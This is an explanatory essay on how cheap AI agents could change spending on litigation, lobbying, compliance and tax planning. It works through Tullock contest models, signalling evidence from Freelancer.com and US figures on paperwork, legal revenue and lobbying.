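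*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can make deals of this kind. Two copies of the same language model crossed a board by giving up a coloured chip for each square, and on many boards they needed chips that only the other player had. In one version they could promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but either could break the promise. When they negotiated contracts in advance and the game enforced them, their joint results could be better than with ordinary trading. The agents did poorly when one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help, which is roughly the situation between an insurer and a patient. The six models tested are well behind today's best, so newer ones may bargain better. But the game enforced its contracts automatically, and a promise to repair a roof is much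 harder to enforce that way.

Cheap advice could also help the weaker side get a better settlement. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that the party with higher legal costs may have to accept a worse one. If fighting would cost the first ferry firm $100,000 and the second $400,000, the second would accept anything above $100,000 and the first would pay no more than $600,000. Settling at the midpoint would give the second firm $350,000, which is $150,000 less than before, even though its case is just as good. If AI made their costs equal, the midpoint would return to $500,000 without either firm filing anything.

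### When threats become cheap too

AI also makes litigation cheaper, which weakens the reason to settle. If each ferry firm can go to court for $3,000, a settlement saves them only $6,000 between them, and a little overconfidence is enough to prevent it. Suppose each firm thinks it has a 55 per cent chance of winning. With lawyers at $300,000 a side, the second firm would accept anything above $250,000 and the first would pay up to $750,000, so they can still settle. With agents at $3,000 a side, the second firm wants at least $547,000 and the first will pay no more than $453,000, so they go to court and a judge has to hear a case that would once have settled.

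Threats become cheaper in the same way. Suppose an agent sends a legal claim that has almost no chance of success but would cost the recipient $2,000 to answer. The recipient saves money by settling for $500, and the sender makes a profit if the claim cost $5 to write. In Coase's terms this is a successful bargain, since both sides do better than they would in court. But it also gives the sender a reason to threaten a thousand more people. Recipients can use agents to answer more cheaply, or refuse to pay anybody. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explores another defence, giving an agent an extra goal that draws threats away from what its principal values. That might limit the harm when somebody carries out a threat, but it wouldn't make threats more expensive to send.

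Bargains are also harder to reach when many people have to agree. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that walks away after two, so they miss a deal that would have suited both. Better software could fix that, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to break an agreement. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies whose automation reduces demand for one another's products. Even with free negotiation, they cannot sustain an agreement to limit automation, because each gains by automating anyway. A hundred companies that agreed to stop lobbying would have the same incentive to break their agreement.

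Coase's idea is least useful for rents that come from the government. Krier acknowledges the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that nobody can force a government to keep a promise about how it will use its power. If taxpayers jointly bought out the beneficiaries of a loophole, the next legislature could reopen it. Krier answers that agents would make favours more visible and could audit public spending. This might deter some deals but would not bind the legislature.

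Shahidi and colleagues do not claim that agents will make markets work better overall. Their 2025 draft said that easy job applications had already led to "excessive congestion in the labor market", with many firms reporting several times as many applications as in previous years. A tailored application used to show that somebody wanted the job enough to spend an evening on it, but it shows much less when an agent can write hundreds. They expect platforms to respond with charges and limits, such as a fee for each post on social media. The final version of the chapter ends by warning that agents might bring "merely rent-redistributive outcomes".

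### Where the two cases part

Optimists and pessimists can agree that cheap agents will lead people to make more claims, and still disagree about total spending. Each claim will cost less to prepare, so total spending will rise only if the amount of work grows by a larger factor than its unit cost falls.

They also disagree about whether the extra claimants are entitled to what they claim. Counting filings cannot settle this, because the count treats a hopeless lawsuit the same as an application for a benefit that someone was owed but had not claimed.

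Molden expects the law to become simpler if the advisers lose their influence, but legislators could instead feel freer to write complicated rules once software can handle them.

The remaining dispute is whether institutions can adapt, since every optimistic argument depends on their doing so. Bailey's litigants need judges with time to hear them, and Krier's bargains need courts to enforce them. Fees, extra staff and AI tools for officials could help, but an agent can start filing claims the day its owner installs it, while a court may wait years for a bigger budget.

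## What contest models predict when effort becomes cheaper

Whether people spend more on a dispute once legal work becomes cheap depends partly on their opponents, because each side's filings make the other side's less effective. Economists study this with contest models. In the standard one, which Gordon Tullock published in 1980, total spending stays the same when effort becomes cheaper. The rivals spend the whole saving on extra work, which the adjudicator then has to read. Total spending changes if AI alters something else about the contest, such as who can afford to take part or how much weight readers give to written text.

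### The Tullock contest

Several rivals compete for a prize worth *V*. Rival *i* produces *x*ᵢ units of effort, for example legal filings, at a cost of *c* each. The rival's chance of winning is

*p*ᵢ = *x*ᵢʳ / (*x*₁ʳ + *x*₂ʳ + … + *x*ₙʳ)

The exponent *r* measures how decisive the contest is. When *r* is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which every filing is a ticket, so a firm that files twice as much as its only rival wins 67 per cent of the time. The same firm wins 59 per cent of the time when *r* is 0.5 and 80 per cent when *r* is 2.

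Each rival's expected profit is *p*ᵢ*V* − *cx*ᵢ. A rival keeps adding filings until one more would raise its expected winnings by only as much as it costs. Writing *S* for the sum of everybody's *x*ʳ, that point comes where

*V* · *r* · *x*ᵢʳ⁻¹ · (*S* − *x*ᵢʳ) / *S*² = *c*

If all *n* rivals are alike, they choose the same *x*, so *S* equals *nx*ʳ and the condition shrinks to *rV*(*n* − 1) / (*n*²*x*) = *c*. Multiplying both sides by *x* gives what each rival spends, and multiplying that by *n* gives the total:

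total spending = *V* · *r*(*n* − 1) / *n*

The cost of a filing, *c*, does not appear in the formula. The formula holds as long as *r* is no larger than *n*/(*n* − 1). Above that, rivals who spent the amount it gives would lose money on average.

In the ferry dispute, *V* is $1 million and *n* is 2. If *r* is 1, each firm spends $250,000, a little less than in the opening example. If a filing costs $10,000, each firm submits 25 of them. If agents cut the cost to $100, each submits 2,500. The firms' combined spending is $500,000 either way, but the court receives 5,000 filings instead of 50. If each filing takes an hour to read, one judge would need more than two years of full-time work to read them all. If the court's time costs $100 an hour, the cost of reading the filings rises from $5,000 to $500,000, and the total cost of the dispute roughly doubles.

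Neither firm can keep the saving because, at first, an extra filing is worth more than the $100 it costs. When both firms have submitted 25 filings, one more raises a firm's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth $9,800. If its rival stopped at 25, a firm would do best to submit 475, at a cost of $47,500, and would win 95 per cent of the time. The rival's best reply to 475 is about 1,700, and the best reply to that is about 2,400. After a few more rounds both firms reach 2,500, where another filing adds about as much to expected winnings as it costs.

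*Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) shows that rivals use up the same share of the prize when effort becomes cheaper, even if they care less about each extra dollar as their gain grows. In the paper's model, effort rises in proportion as its unit cost falls, which offsets the saving.

Models of signalling, in which people spend effort or money to demonstrate an ability that others cannot see, give a similar result. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) calculates the share of the benefit from signalling that people use up in doing it. In the paper's main case the share is *β*/(*β* + *σ*), where *β* measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived ability and *σ* measures how much easier the effort is for abler people. In the textbook example both equal 1, so half the benefit is lost. Making an exam easier for everybody does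 not change the share, because students then have to do more to stand out.

### What the cancellation depends on

The cost of effort has to fall by the same proportion no matter how much effort a company buys. Human legal work tends to cost more per hour as a company buys more of it, because once its usual lawyers are fully booked, it has to pay for overtime or hire a second law firm that must learn the case from the beginning. But a company can run a thousand copies of an AI agent at about the same price per copy.

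By Frankel and Kartik's formula, *n* rivals in a Tullock contest together spend (1/*γ*)(*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize when *r* is 1 and the cost of effort *x* rises as *x*^*γ*. If cost rises with the square of effort, so that *γ* is 2, the two ferry firms spend $250,000 between them. If agents then make every filing cost the same, *γ* falls to 1 and the firms spend $500,000. AI could therefore double spending by removing the bottleneck of human experts, even though a simple price cut would have had no effect.

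The cancellation also requires that only the ratio of efforts matters, so that 2,500 filings against 2,500 gives the same odds as 25 against 25. Some contests depend on the difference instead. If a fund scores 1,000 applications with some random error and gives $10,000 to each of the 200 with the highest scores, a three-point lead helps an applicant equally whether the typical score is 40 or 80.

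*Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a contest of this type in which effort *e* costs *Ae*². Applicants work until the cost of the next unit of effort, 2*Ae*, equals its benefit, which does not shrink when everybody's applications improve. Halving *A* therefore doubles each applicant's effort, and spending also doubles, because (*A*/2)(2*e*)² = 2*Ae*². If applicants used to spend $500 each, their total rises from $500,000 to $1 million, half of what the fund gives away. This model probably fits grant schemes that score applications better than Tullock's raffle does, but the raffle is a better fit when a judge weighs two sets of arguments against each other.

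### When the weaker side can afford to fight

Tullock's formula for total spending assumes that rivals pay the same for effort. Often they don't, because a large company has lawyers on staff and its opponent has to hire one by the hour. With two rivals, unequal costs *c*₁ and *c*₂, and *r* at 1, the calculation gives a surprising result. Both sides spend the same amount of money,

*Vc*₁*c*₂ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)²

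although the side with lower costs gets more work for it and usually wins.

| Weaker side's cost per filing, relative to the stronger side's | Each side spends | Total | Weaker side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | $9,800 | $20,000 | 1% |
| 10 times as high | $83,000 | $165,000 | 9% |
| 3 times as high | $187,500 | $375,000 | 25% |
| Equal | $250,000 | $500,000 | 50% |

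When the odds are lopsided, the weaker side sees little point in spending much and the stronger side doesn't need to. If AI removes a tenfold gap in costs, total spending triples. Most of that increase, $210,000, comes from narrowing the gap from tenfold to threefold. If only the large company had good agents, the contest would become more unequal and total spending would fall.

Closing a tenfold gap in costs raises the weaker side's expected profit from about $8,000 to $250,000 and cuts the stronger side's from $826,000 to $250,000. Their combined profit falls by about $335,000 because they spend that much more on the dispute. In this model, the cheap expertise that optimists hope will widen access to the courts therefore makes each dispute more expensive. The change may still be worthwhile, because the model does not include who is in the right. A tenant with a good case who wins 9 per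 cent of the time because lawyers are expensive is losing something the law was meant to protect.

With three or more rivals, high costs can keep one out. According to *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), when three rivals value the prize equally, one stays out if its unit cost exceeds the other two's combined. If two ferry firms pay $100 a filing and a third would pay $300, the third stays out and the other two spend $500,000 in total. If the third firm's cost also falls to $100, it competes and total spending rises to $667,000.

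### Prizes that were too small to contest

Before submitting anything, a party has to learn that a prize exists, find out the rules and hire somebody who understands them. AI agents reduce both this one-time entry cost and the cost of each filing.

In a contest that anyone can enter, with *r* at 1, each of *n* identical rivals wins *V*/*n* on average and spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² on effort, which leaves *V*/*n*² before the entry cost. Parties keep entering as long as that amount covers the entry cost. If the prize is $30,000 and entry costs $10,000, one party enters and wins unopposed, because a second would expect only $7,500 before the entry cost. If entry costs $500, seven parties enter. Together they spend about $25,700 on effort and $3,500 on entry, for a total of about $29,200, compared with $10,000 when only one party enters.

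| Prize | Parties at a $10,000 entry cost | Total spending | Parties at a $500 entry cost | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0 | $0 | 3 | $4,800 |
| $30,000 | 1 | $10,000 | 7 | $29,200 |
| $1,000,000 | 10 | $1,000,000 | 44 | $999,000 |

Cheap entry hardly changes total spending on the million-dollar prize. The ten original rivals together already spent the full value of the prize, and with 44 rivals each simply spends less. This is the complete dissipation in Krueger's model, which Higgins, Shughart and Tollison describe in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* as spending $1 to capture $1. The new spending comes from small prizes that previously only one party, or nobody, thought worth pursuing. A government that gives out many small grants or permits therefore has more reason to worry about cheap entry than one that auctions a few large licences.

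Some contests, such as a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, are closed to outsiders however cheap it is to hire an agent. The entry cost still determines whether the landlord sues and whether the tenant replies. When a debtor answers a claim that used to succeed by default, a one-party contest becomes a two-party one, and total spending rises for the same reason as with the $30,000 prize.

### When readers discount cheap text

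With two rivals, total spending is *rV*/2, so it is proportional to decisiveness, *r*. The ferry firms spend $250,000 between them when *r* is 0.5, $500,000 when it is 1 and the full $1 million when it is 2. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that the value of *r* at which total spending equals the prize falls as the number of rivals rises, from 2 with two rivals to 1.5 with three.

As *r* grows without limit, the contest becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which whoever spends most wins and everybody loses what they spent. Two equal firms then have no best fixed budget, because either could win by spending a dollar more than the other. Hillman and Long show that each firm instead picks a sum at random between zero and $1 million. Together they spend $1 million on average, but they may spend much more or much less in any single contest. In *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking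 contests*, Baye, Kovenock and De Vries calculate that half the time, two rivals together spend more than the prize is worth, and that this share falls towards 44 per cent as the number of rivals grows.

Spending in an all-pay auction falls sharply when the contestants value the prize unequally. If the licence is worth $1 million to one firm and $200,000 to the other, the first never needs to spend more than $200,000, and the second usually spends nothing. Together they spend $120,000 on average.

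AI could raise or lower *r*. A reader who knows that anybody can produce fifty polished pages may give less weight to extra pages, which would lower *r*. An agency that uses its own software to compare every argument on both sides might notice small differences in preparation that a tired official would miss, which would raise it.

The best evidence that readers discount text that takes little effort to write comes from job applications. On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely proposals for coding jobs matched what the employer had asked for. Bids ranged from $30 to $250, and before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailoring took time, and workers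 who did it were more likely to finish the job successfully. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the work would succeed.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than 5 million letters on the same platform from before and after 19 April 2023, when it gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a tailored letter. After the launch, the link between tailoring and employer replies weakened by 52 per cent, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers could not see who had used the button, and the link with replies weakened by 36 per cent even among letters written without it, so people who still wrote their own letters gained less from tailoring them.

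These figures show readers reacting within a month of the launch in the direction that lowers *r*, though they do not measure *r* itself. In the ferry contest, halving *r* to 0.5 would halve what the firms spend. But with filings at $100, each firm would still submit 1,250, so the court would receive 2,500 instead of the original 50.

Discounting also loses the information that effort had carried. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. In it, employers hired workers from the top fifth of the ability range 19 per cent less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. The total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent, partly because workers no longer spent time on proposals.

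The real market did better than the simulated one, as Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring rates or wages. Employers gave 22 per cent more weight to a worker's reputation on the platform when deciding whom to contact, which favours established workers over newcomers. A court or tax office may find it harder to screen claims this way, since most people who file a claim have no record of earlier ones, and officials cannot ignore a submission just because it looks too easy to write.

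The number of applications did not jump either, but Cui and colleagues point out that the platform limits each worker's bids. Free members get six a month. Without such a limit, readers may receive far more text, with each piece less informative.

When writing becomes easier, signalling can also become more wasteful as long as readers still trust what is written. The button gave the most help to workers who had previously written generic letters. In Frankel and Kartik's formula, *σ* falls when effort becomes easier mainly for the less able. If *σ* falls from 1 to 0.5 and *β* stays at 1, the share of the benefit that people use up rises from 50 to 67 per cent. On Freelancer.com, employers gave the letters less weight, which worked against this effect by reducing what workers could gain from a tailored letter.

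### Larger prizes and repeated contests

In Tullock's formula, doubling the prize doubles the total spending. If AI makes a port busier and the ferry licence rises in value from $1 million to $2 million, the two firms together spend $1 million fighting over it. General progress increases rent-seeking in this way in Glode and Ordoñez's model. If AI instead made ferries easy to replace and the licence fell in value to $400,000, the firms would spend $200,000.

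If challenges cost less, winners might also have to defend what they have won more often. Hillman and Long note that the full future value of a rent may overstate the prize, because rivals may contest it again or a change of policy may end it. If the licence earns $100,000 a year for ten years, one contest for all ten years costs $500,000. Ten annual contests at $50,000 each cost the same in total, ignoring interest. Repetition adds to spending only through costs that the parties pay each time, such as entry costs, and agents are reducing those.

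### One taxpayer and a fixed rule

When two sides compete, each side's effort undoes the other's gains. This doesn't happen when a taxpayer looks for deductions, because the taxpayer has no rival and the tax code stays the same however hard anyone searches it.

Suppose that *x* hours of planning save a taxpayer $4,000 × √*x*, so each extra hour saves less than the one before. The taxpayer buys hours until the next one saves only what it costs. If an hour costs *c* dollars, the taxpayer buys 4,000,000/*c*² hours and spends 4,000,000/*c* dollars. Halving the hourly cost therefore quadruples the hours bought and doubles total spending.

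| Cost per hour | Hours | Spending on planning | Tax saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 25 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $200 | 100 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| $100 | 400 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| $80 | 625 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| $4 | 625 | $2,500 | $100,000 |

At $80 an hour, planning wipes out the whole tax bill, so no further hours are worth buying. Below that price, spending on planning falls as the hourly price does, reaching $2,500 at $4 an hour. The economy wastes less effort on tax planning than it did at the start, but the government collects nothing.

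The doubling of spending depends on savings rising with the square root of effort. If each doubling of effort saved the same further sum, spending would stay constant as the cost of effort fell. If a taxpayer could use only two or three deductions, an agent would find them all in minutes and spending would drop at once. The doubling of spending applies to people with complicated affairs, who can always find another arrangement to try. Once the tax office responds with audits and challenges, the taxpayer has a rival and is in a contest again.

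### What the formulas leave out

The basic formula assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to somebody with much to gain and somebody with little. Dickson and colleagues drop that assumption. If the value people place on a gain rises only with its square root, doubling the prize raises spending by 41 per cent instead of 100. Rivals may then spend more than a small prize is worth, but much less than a large one. This would help explain why real lobbying spending looks small beside the sums at stake.

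In laboratory experiments, which mostly use small prizes, subjects usually spend more than the basic formula predicts, even after plenty of practice. Their combined spending often exceeds the prize. Some subjects pay to compete even when there is no prize, and they also spend more than others when there is one. In the formula, enjoyment of winning adds to *V*. If two neighbours fight over $1,000 and each values winning itself at another $1,000, the formula predicts that they will spend $1,000 between them instead of $500. Agents that calculated without anger might bring spending down towards the basic prediction, unless their principals told them to win whatever the cost.

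Budgets also limit what people spend on a dispute. A tenant with $20,000 cannot spend $250,000 on one, even if it would be a good investment. Cheaper filings don't change that limit, so a money budget alone does not upset the cancellation. A limit on time is different, because someone who had ten free evenings for a dispute and used all ten can now get a hundred evenings' work from an agent. People also don't always behave as the theory predicts. In *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam gave experimental subjects low, medium or high budgets for a contest in which the theory predicts that all three groups will spend the same. Spending rose from the low to the medium budget, then fell at the high one.

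Many disputes go through several rounds, such as a decision, an appeal and a second appeal. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that the two sides in such a contest always spend less in total, on average, than the prize is worth, partly because a side that falls behind puts in less effort. The upper limit on their average spending gets closer to the full value of the prize as the minimum number of rounds needed to win increases. Rivals tend to spend less when they don't know how many others are competing, at least if extra effort brings diminishing returns. An agent that tracked rivals' filings would reduce that uncertainty.

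The formula's most important omission is the merits of the case. They can be added as a number *a* that multiplies the first firm's filings, so that *a* is 1 when neither side has the better case and higher when the evidence favours the first firm. With *r* at 1, each side then spends *Va*/(1 + *a*)². If *a* is 4, each ferry firm spends $160,000 and the first wins 80 per cent of the time. If *a* is 9, each spends $90,000 and the first wins 90 per cent of the time. An adjudicator who sees the merits clearly thus reduces spending on both sides without limiting anybody's filings. But an adjudicator with 5,000 filings to read may see the merits less clearly. If cheaper text pushed *a* from 9 back to 1 in this way, it would raise the firms' total spending from $180,000 to $500,000.

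Tullock also assumes that the effort itself creates nothing of value. Frankel and Kartik test a similar assumption by comparing a labour market with signalling to one in which employers cannot tell workers apart. In one version, where *β* and *σ* are both 2, signalling uses up half the benefit. Workers as a group are still better off with signalling if their abilities vary enough (here, if the standard deviation exceeds the average), because it lets firms invest most in the workers who will make the best use of the investment. Filings that help a court find the rightful holder of a licence may also bring a net benefit.

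## How much is spent on compliance, tax planning, lobbying and lawsuits

Nobody publishes a national total for rent-seeking. The closest US figures cover tax paperwork, regulatory compliance, legal fees and lobbying, and each includes work that isn't rent-seeking. Complying with federal taxes costs roughly half a trillion dollars a year, including the value of people's time. Law firms take in about $450 billion, and registered lobbying costs about $5 billion. Legal revenue and lobbying both jumped in 2025, but there is little evidence that cheap AI caused either increase.

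### Where the figures come from

Brady (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of the Tax Code*, estimates that Americans will spend 6.93 billion hours on their federal taxes for 2025. The hours come from the IRS, which must by law estimate how long each form takes and does so with a model based on taxpayer surveys and its own records. Brady, of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a think tank, values this time at $320 billion by multiplying the hours by $46.15, an average worker's hourly pay and benefits. Taxpayers also spend at least $157 billion in cash, mainly on advisers and software, which brings the total to $477 billion.

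The $320 billion is the estimated value of people's time rather than money they spent, so the total depends on how the analyst values that time. The Tax Foundation, another think tank, valued most business hours at an accountant's rate of $58.45 and estimated a total of $536 billion in 2025. Brady's method gives $464 billion for almost the same number of hours. American Action Forum's *Tracker* (2026) adds a value for time only where the IRS gives no cash cost, and its figures imply a total of about $300 billion. All three groups favour simpler taxes or lighter paperwork. According to The Washington Times (2026), the National Taxpayers Union says it persuaded the IRS to revise a cost estimate that had used unrealistic hourly rates for tax advisers.

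Taxes account for 61 per cent of the 11.4 billion hours a year that Americans spend on federal paperwork. The Code of Federal Regulations (*5 CFR Part 1320*) defines the paperwork burden as the time, effort and money people spend providing information to an agency. This includes the cost of reporting a factory's emissions but not the cost of installing filters on its chimneys.

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates that firms spent an average of 1.34 per cent of their wage bill on regulation between 2002 and 2014, or 3.33 per cent on a broader definition that includes tax. Trebbi and colleagues marked 829 of 19,636 descriptions of American workers' tasks as related to regulation. Compliance officers spend about 34 per cent of their time on such tasks, and people in many other jobs spend a little. The researchers combined these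 shares with a government survey of pay at about 1.2 million workplaces.

The national cost of compliance in 2014 was between $79 billion and $289 billion, depending on how compliance is defined and whether equipment is included. It had grown by about 1 per cent a year after inflation, half as fast as the economy. Firms with around 500 employees spent the largest share of their wage bill on compliance. Their share was 47 per cent higher than that of the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than that of the largest. Small firms are exempt from many rules, and large firms can spread the cost of specialists over more employees. AI agents could narrow the gap by giving mid-sized firms cheap specialist help.

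Counting only compliance officers misses most of this work. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* lists 418,000 of them in 2024. At the median salary of $80,730 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports for May 2025, they would earn about $34 billion a year.

Revenue from legal services in the United States was $446 billion in 2025, the sum of the quarterly figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5411* (2026). Businesses paid about two-thirds of it, according to the Bureau's *Revenue from Businesses for 5411* (2026). The total includes everything law firms do, from wills to mergers, but excludes the work of companies' own legal departments.

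Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026) puts federal lobbying spending in 2025 at $5.3 billion, and *Lobbying firms took in a record $5 billion in 2025* (Sullivan and Ngo, 2026) puts it at $5.08 billion. Both figures come from filings in which lobbyists must disclose their clients, the issues they work on and what they earn. The Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* explains that an exact count is difficult because a client and its lobbying firm may both report the same payment.

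| What the figure counts | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on federal taxes | 6.93 billion hours, valued at $320 billion | Tax year 2025 | Brady, from IRS estimates |
| Cash spent on complying with federal taxes | At least $157 billion | Tax year 2025 | Brady, from IRS estimates |
| All federal paperwork, including tax | 11.4 billion hours | 2026 | Brady, from agencies' estimates |
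| Firms' spending on regulatory compliance | 1.34 to 3.33 per cent of wages | Average, 2002–14 | Trebbi and colleagues |
| Compliance officers | 418,000 people | 2024 | O*NET OnLine |
| Law firms' revenue | $446 billion | 2025 | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Registered federal lobbying | $5.3 billion | 2025 | Bloomberg Government |

Adding up the rows would count some work twice, because the paperwork hours include the tax hours and law firms also give tax advice.

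### How much of it could be rent-seeking

Most compliance spending goes on following rules that may be worth having. In *Why longer regulations aren't necessarily more complex*, the finance professor Colliard notes that detailed rules let policymakers target particular risks more precisely. Needless complexity can cost European banks billions of euros, but the amount spent does not show which rules are useless. Trebbi and colleagues measure only the costs of regulation, not its benefits.

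No official figure separates out tax planning either. The IRS counts it together with keeping records, learning the rules and completing the return. The IRS estimate also leaves out the cost of running a business differently to pay less tax, which may be more wasteful than the planning itself.

Brady's figures allow a rough division between compliance and tax planning. The form brokers use to report customers' share sales to the IRS alone accounts for 2.18 billion hours, and brokers have nothing to gain from describing those sales cleverly. Households without business income spend about eight hours each on their returns. More than 90 per cent of taxpayers claim a standard deduction instead of listing their expenses, so they have little to plan.

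Most of the opportunity is in business returns, depreciation schedules and the returns of individuals with business income. These take about 2.3 billion hours, a third of the total, but account for about $109 billion, or 70 per cent, of the cash spent, because these taxpayers pay more for advice. Much of this work is still ordinary bookkeeping.

Legal revenue is harder to divide because the Census total does not separate lawsuits from contracts, and a well-drafted contract may prevent a lawsuit. A larger share of lobbying is probably rent-seeking, but some of it is defensive. Harvard's lobbying spending rose by half in 2025, when the administration was trying to cut its research funding. Whether Harvard was defending a rent depends on the value of the research.

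Hillman and Long explain that economists usually estimate the waste from rent-seeking indirectly or infer it from contest models. These models can predict far more spending than anybody has observed, especially on lobbying.

### The Tullock puzzle

By March 2026, the American government had collected about $166 billion from tariffs that President Trump imposed under emergency powers. All federal lobbying in 2025 cost about 3 per cent of that. Trade made up 7 per cent of the filings on the sixteen issues that Bloomberg Government lists. If its share of the money was similar, companies spent less than $400 million on lobbying over trade. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent only $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, though this was more than any other big technology company.

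Economists call this mismatch between small spending and large prizes the Tullock puzzle. Part of the explanation could be that the register is incomplete. People have to register only if they spend at least a fifth of their time on lobbying and contact officials at least twice, and many well-connected advisers do not register as lobbyists. But even if true spending were ten times the recorded amount, it would be about 1 per cent of the $4.9 trillion the government collects in taxes. AI could make the register less complete, because a company that used an agent to write to officials might never need a registered lobbyist.

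Extra lobbying may also have little effect on who wins. If two equal sides had spent the whole $5.3 billion fighting over the $166 billion, decisiveness, *r*, would be only 0.06 under the standard contest formula. Officials may care more about voters or their own convictions than about another briefing paper. If so, cheaper briefing papers would not raise total spending or win many more favours.

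One of Tullock's two explanations is that democratic politicians cannot openly hand out public money, so they deliver favours in roundabout, inefficient ways. His example was bus drivers who drive nearly empty buses on pointless routes. Giving them the money directly would cost less, but voters would object. The drivers' rent is therefore much smaller than the public's loss, and they have less reason to lobby for it. Cheaper lobbying would not remove this limit on what lobbying can gain, though an AI agent might loosen it by finding less visible ways to deliver a favour.

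Tullock's other explanation is that lobbyists often seek benefits for a whole group, and each member hopes that somebody else will pay. Suppose a rule is worth $10,000 to each of 100 ferry firms, or $1 million in total. If a campaign for the rule costs $50,000, no firm will pay for it alone. If AI agents cut the cost to $5,000, any one firm would profit from paying for the whole campaign. If this explanation is right, cheaper lobbying could lead to campaigns that nobody would have run before, and total spending could rise.

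Another explanation, from Dickson and colleagues, is that each extra dollar matters less as the prize grows. If the value rivals place on a prize rises with the square root of its size, two rivals who spent 50 per cent of a $1 million prize would spend 5 per cent of a $100 million prize and 0.5 per cent of a $10 billion one. This could apply within a company if the person who sets the lobbying budget cares about status as well as profit. In this model, if lobbying became cheaper, rivals would spend the same amount and do more of it.

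Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argued in 2003 that American campaign contributions come mostly from individuals who give as a way to take part in politics, and that the money buys little influence over policy. Cheaper drafting gives such donors no obvious reason to contribute more. The argument fits companies' lobbying budgets less well.

The free-rider explanation is the most worrying of these if AI makes lobbying much cheaper, because it implies that many profitable campaigns would go ahead if they cost less. But it cannot explain all of the puzzle, because a single large company can have billions at stake and still spend only a few million.

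### Have the totals risen faster since 2022?

ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, so if AI has caused a surge in rent-seeking, spending should have grown faster after that year than before it. The table shows the longest comparable series, not adjusted for inflation.

| | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on federal taxes (billions) | 8.02 | 6.08 | 6.55 | 7.93 | 7.07 | 6.93 |
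| Cash spent on individual and business income tax returns ($ billions) | 90 | 82 | 102 | 112 | 120 | 129 |
| Federal lobbying ($ billions) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 5.3 |

Changes in the tax hours mostly reflect changes in how the IRS makes its estimates. The fall in 2020 came from correcting an overestimate of the time businesses spent. The rise in 2023 reflects new rules for reporting sales of digital assets, such as cryptocurrency. According to the Tax Foundation, the estimate for the form brokers file jumped from 674 million hours in 2022 to almost 2.2 billion, and the new figure may already be out of date. Excluding that form, the total fell from about 5.9 billion hours in 2022 to 4.7 billion in 2025, though revised estimates account for much of that fall too.

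The same changes affect the count of all federal paperwork. The Office of Management and Budget (2023) reported 11.4 billion hours for fiscal 2018, the same as Brady's latest figure. Between those two counts, the total fell to 9.97 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information*, and then rose above 12.1 billion in 2024. The larger estimate for the brokers' form could explain most of that rise.

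Cash spending on income tax returns grew by about 8 per cent a year after 2022, compared with 12 per cent a year over the previous two years. The IRS's total for all tax forms rose faster, by 51 per cent between 2022 and 2025, but about half of that increase came from other forms. The IRS put the cost of all those other forms together at $1.8 billion in 2022, and the cost of the employers' quarterly return alone at $19.6 billion in 2025. Employers had been filing that return for years, so the IRS had probably just started to estimate its cost properly.

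The hours spent on business tax returns fell by 10 per cent between 2022 and 2025, while cash spending on them rose by a third. The IRS attributes the shift to greater use of paid preparers, software and specialist advice. This may include AI products, but the IRS does not identify them in its figures.

Spending on lobbying grew by about 3.5 per cent a year in the first two years after ChatGPT appeared, down from about 6 per cent a year over the previous three, then jumped by 18 per cent in 2025. Bloomberg Government attributes the jump mainly to tariffs, the new tax law and the importance of access to the president. Lobbying of the White House and the president's executive office rose by more than 70 per cent. Revenue at Checkmate Government Relations, a firm with close ties to the president's circle, rose from $70,000 to $22.2 million. Clients were paying for personal connections, which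 AI does not make cheaper.

One sign suggests that it may have become cheaper for organisations to start lobbying. Sullivan and Ngo found that the number of organisations reporting lobbying rose by 12 per cent in 2025, while the number of lobbyists rose by only 5 per cent and some of the largest spenders cut back. Tariffs that affected thousands of importers could also have had this effect. Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms* reported that by the third quarter of 2026 some firms had record revenue while others had declines. Adjusted for inflation, the previous annual record for lobbying spending was set in 2009, so spending took 16 years to return to a level it first reached without AI.

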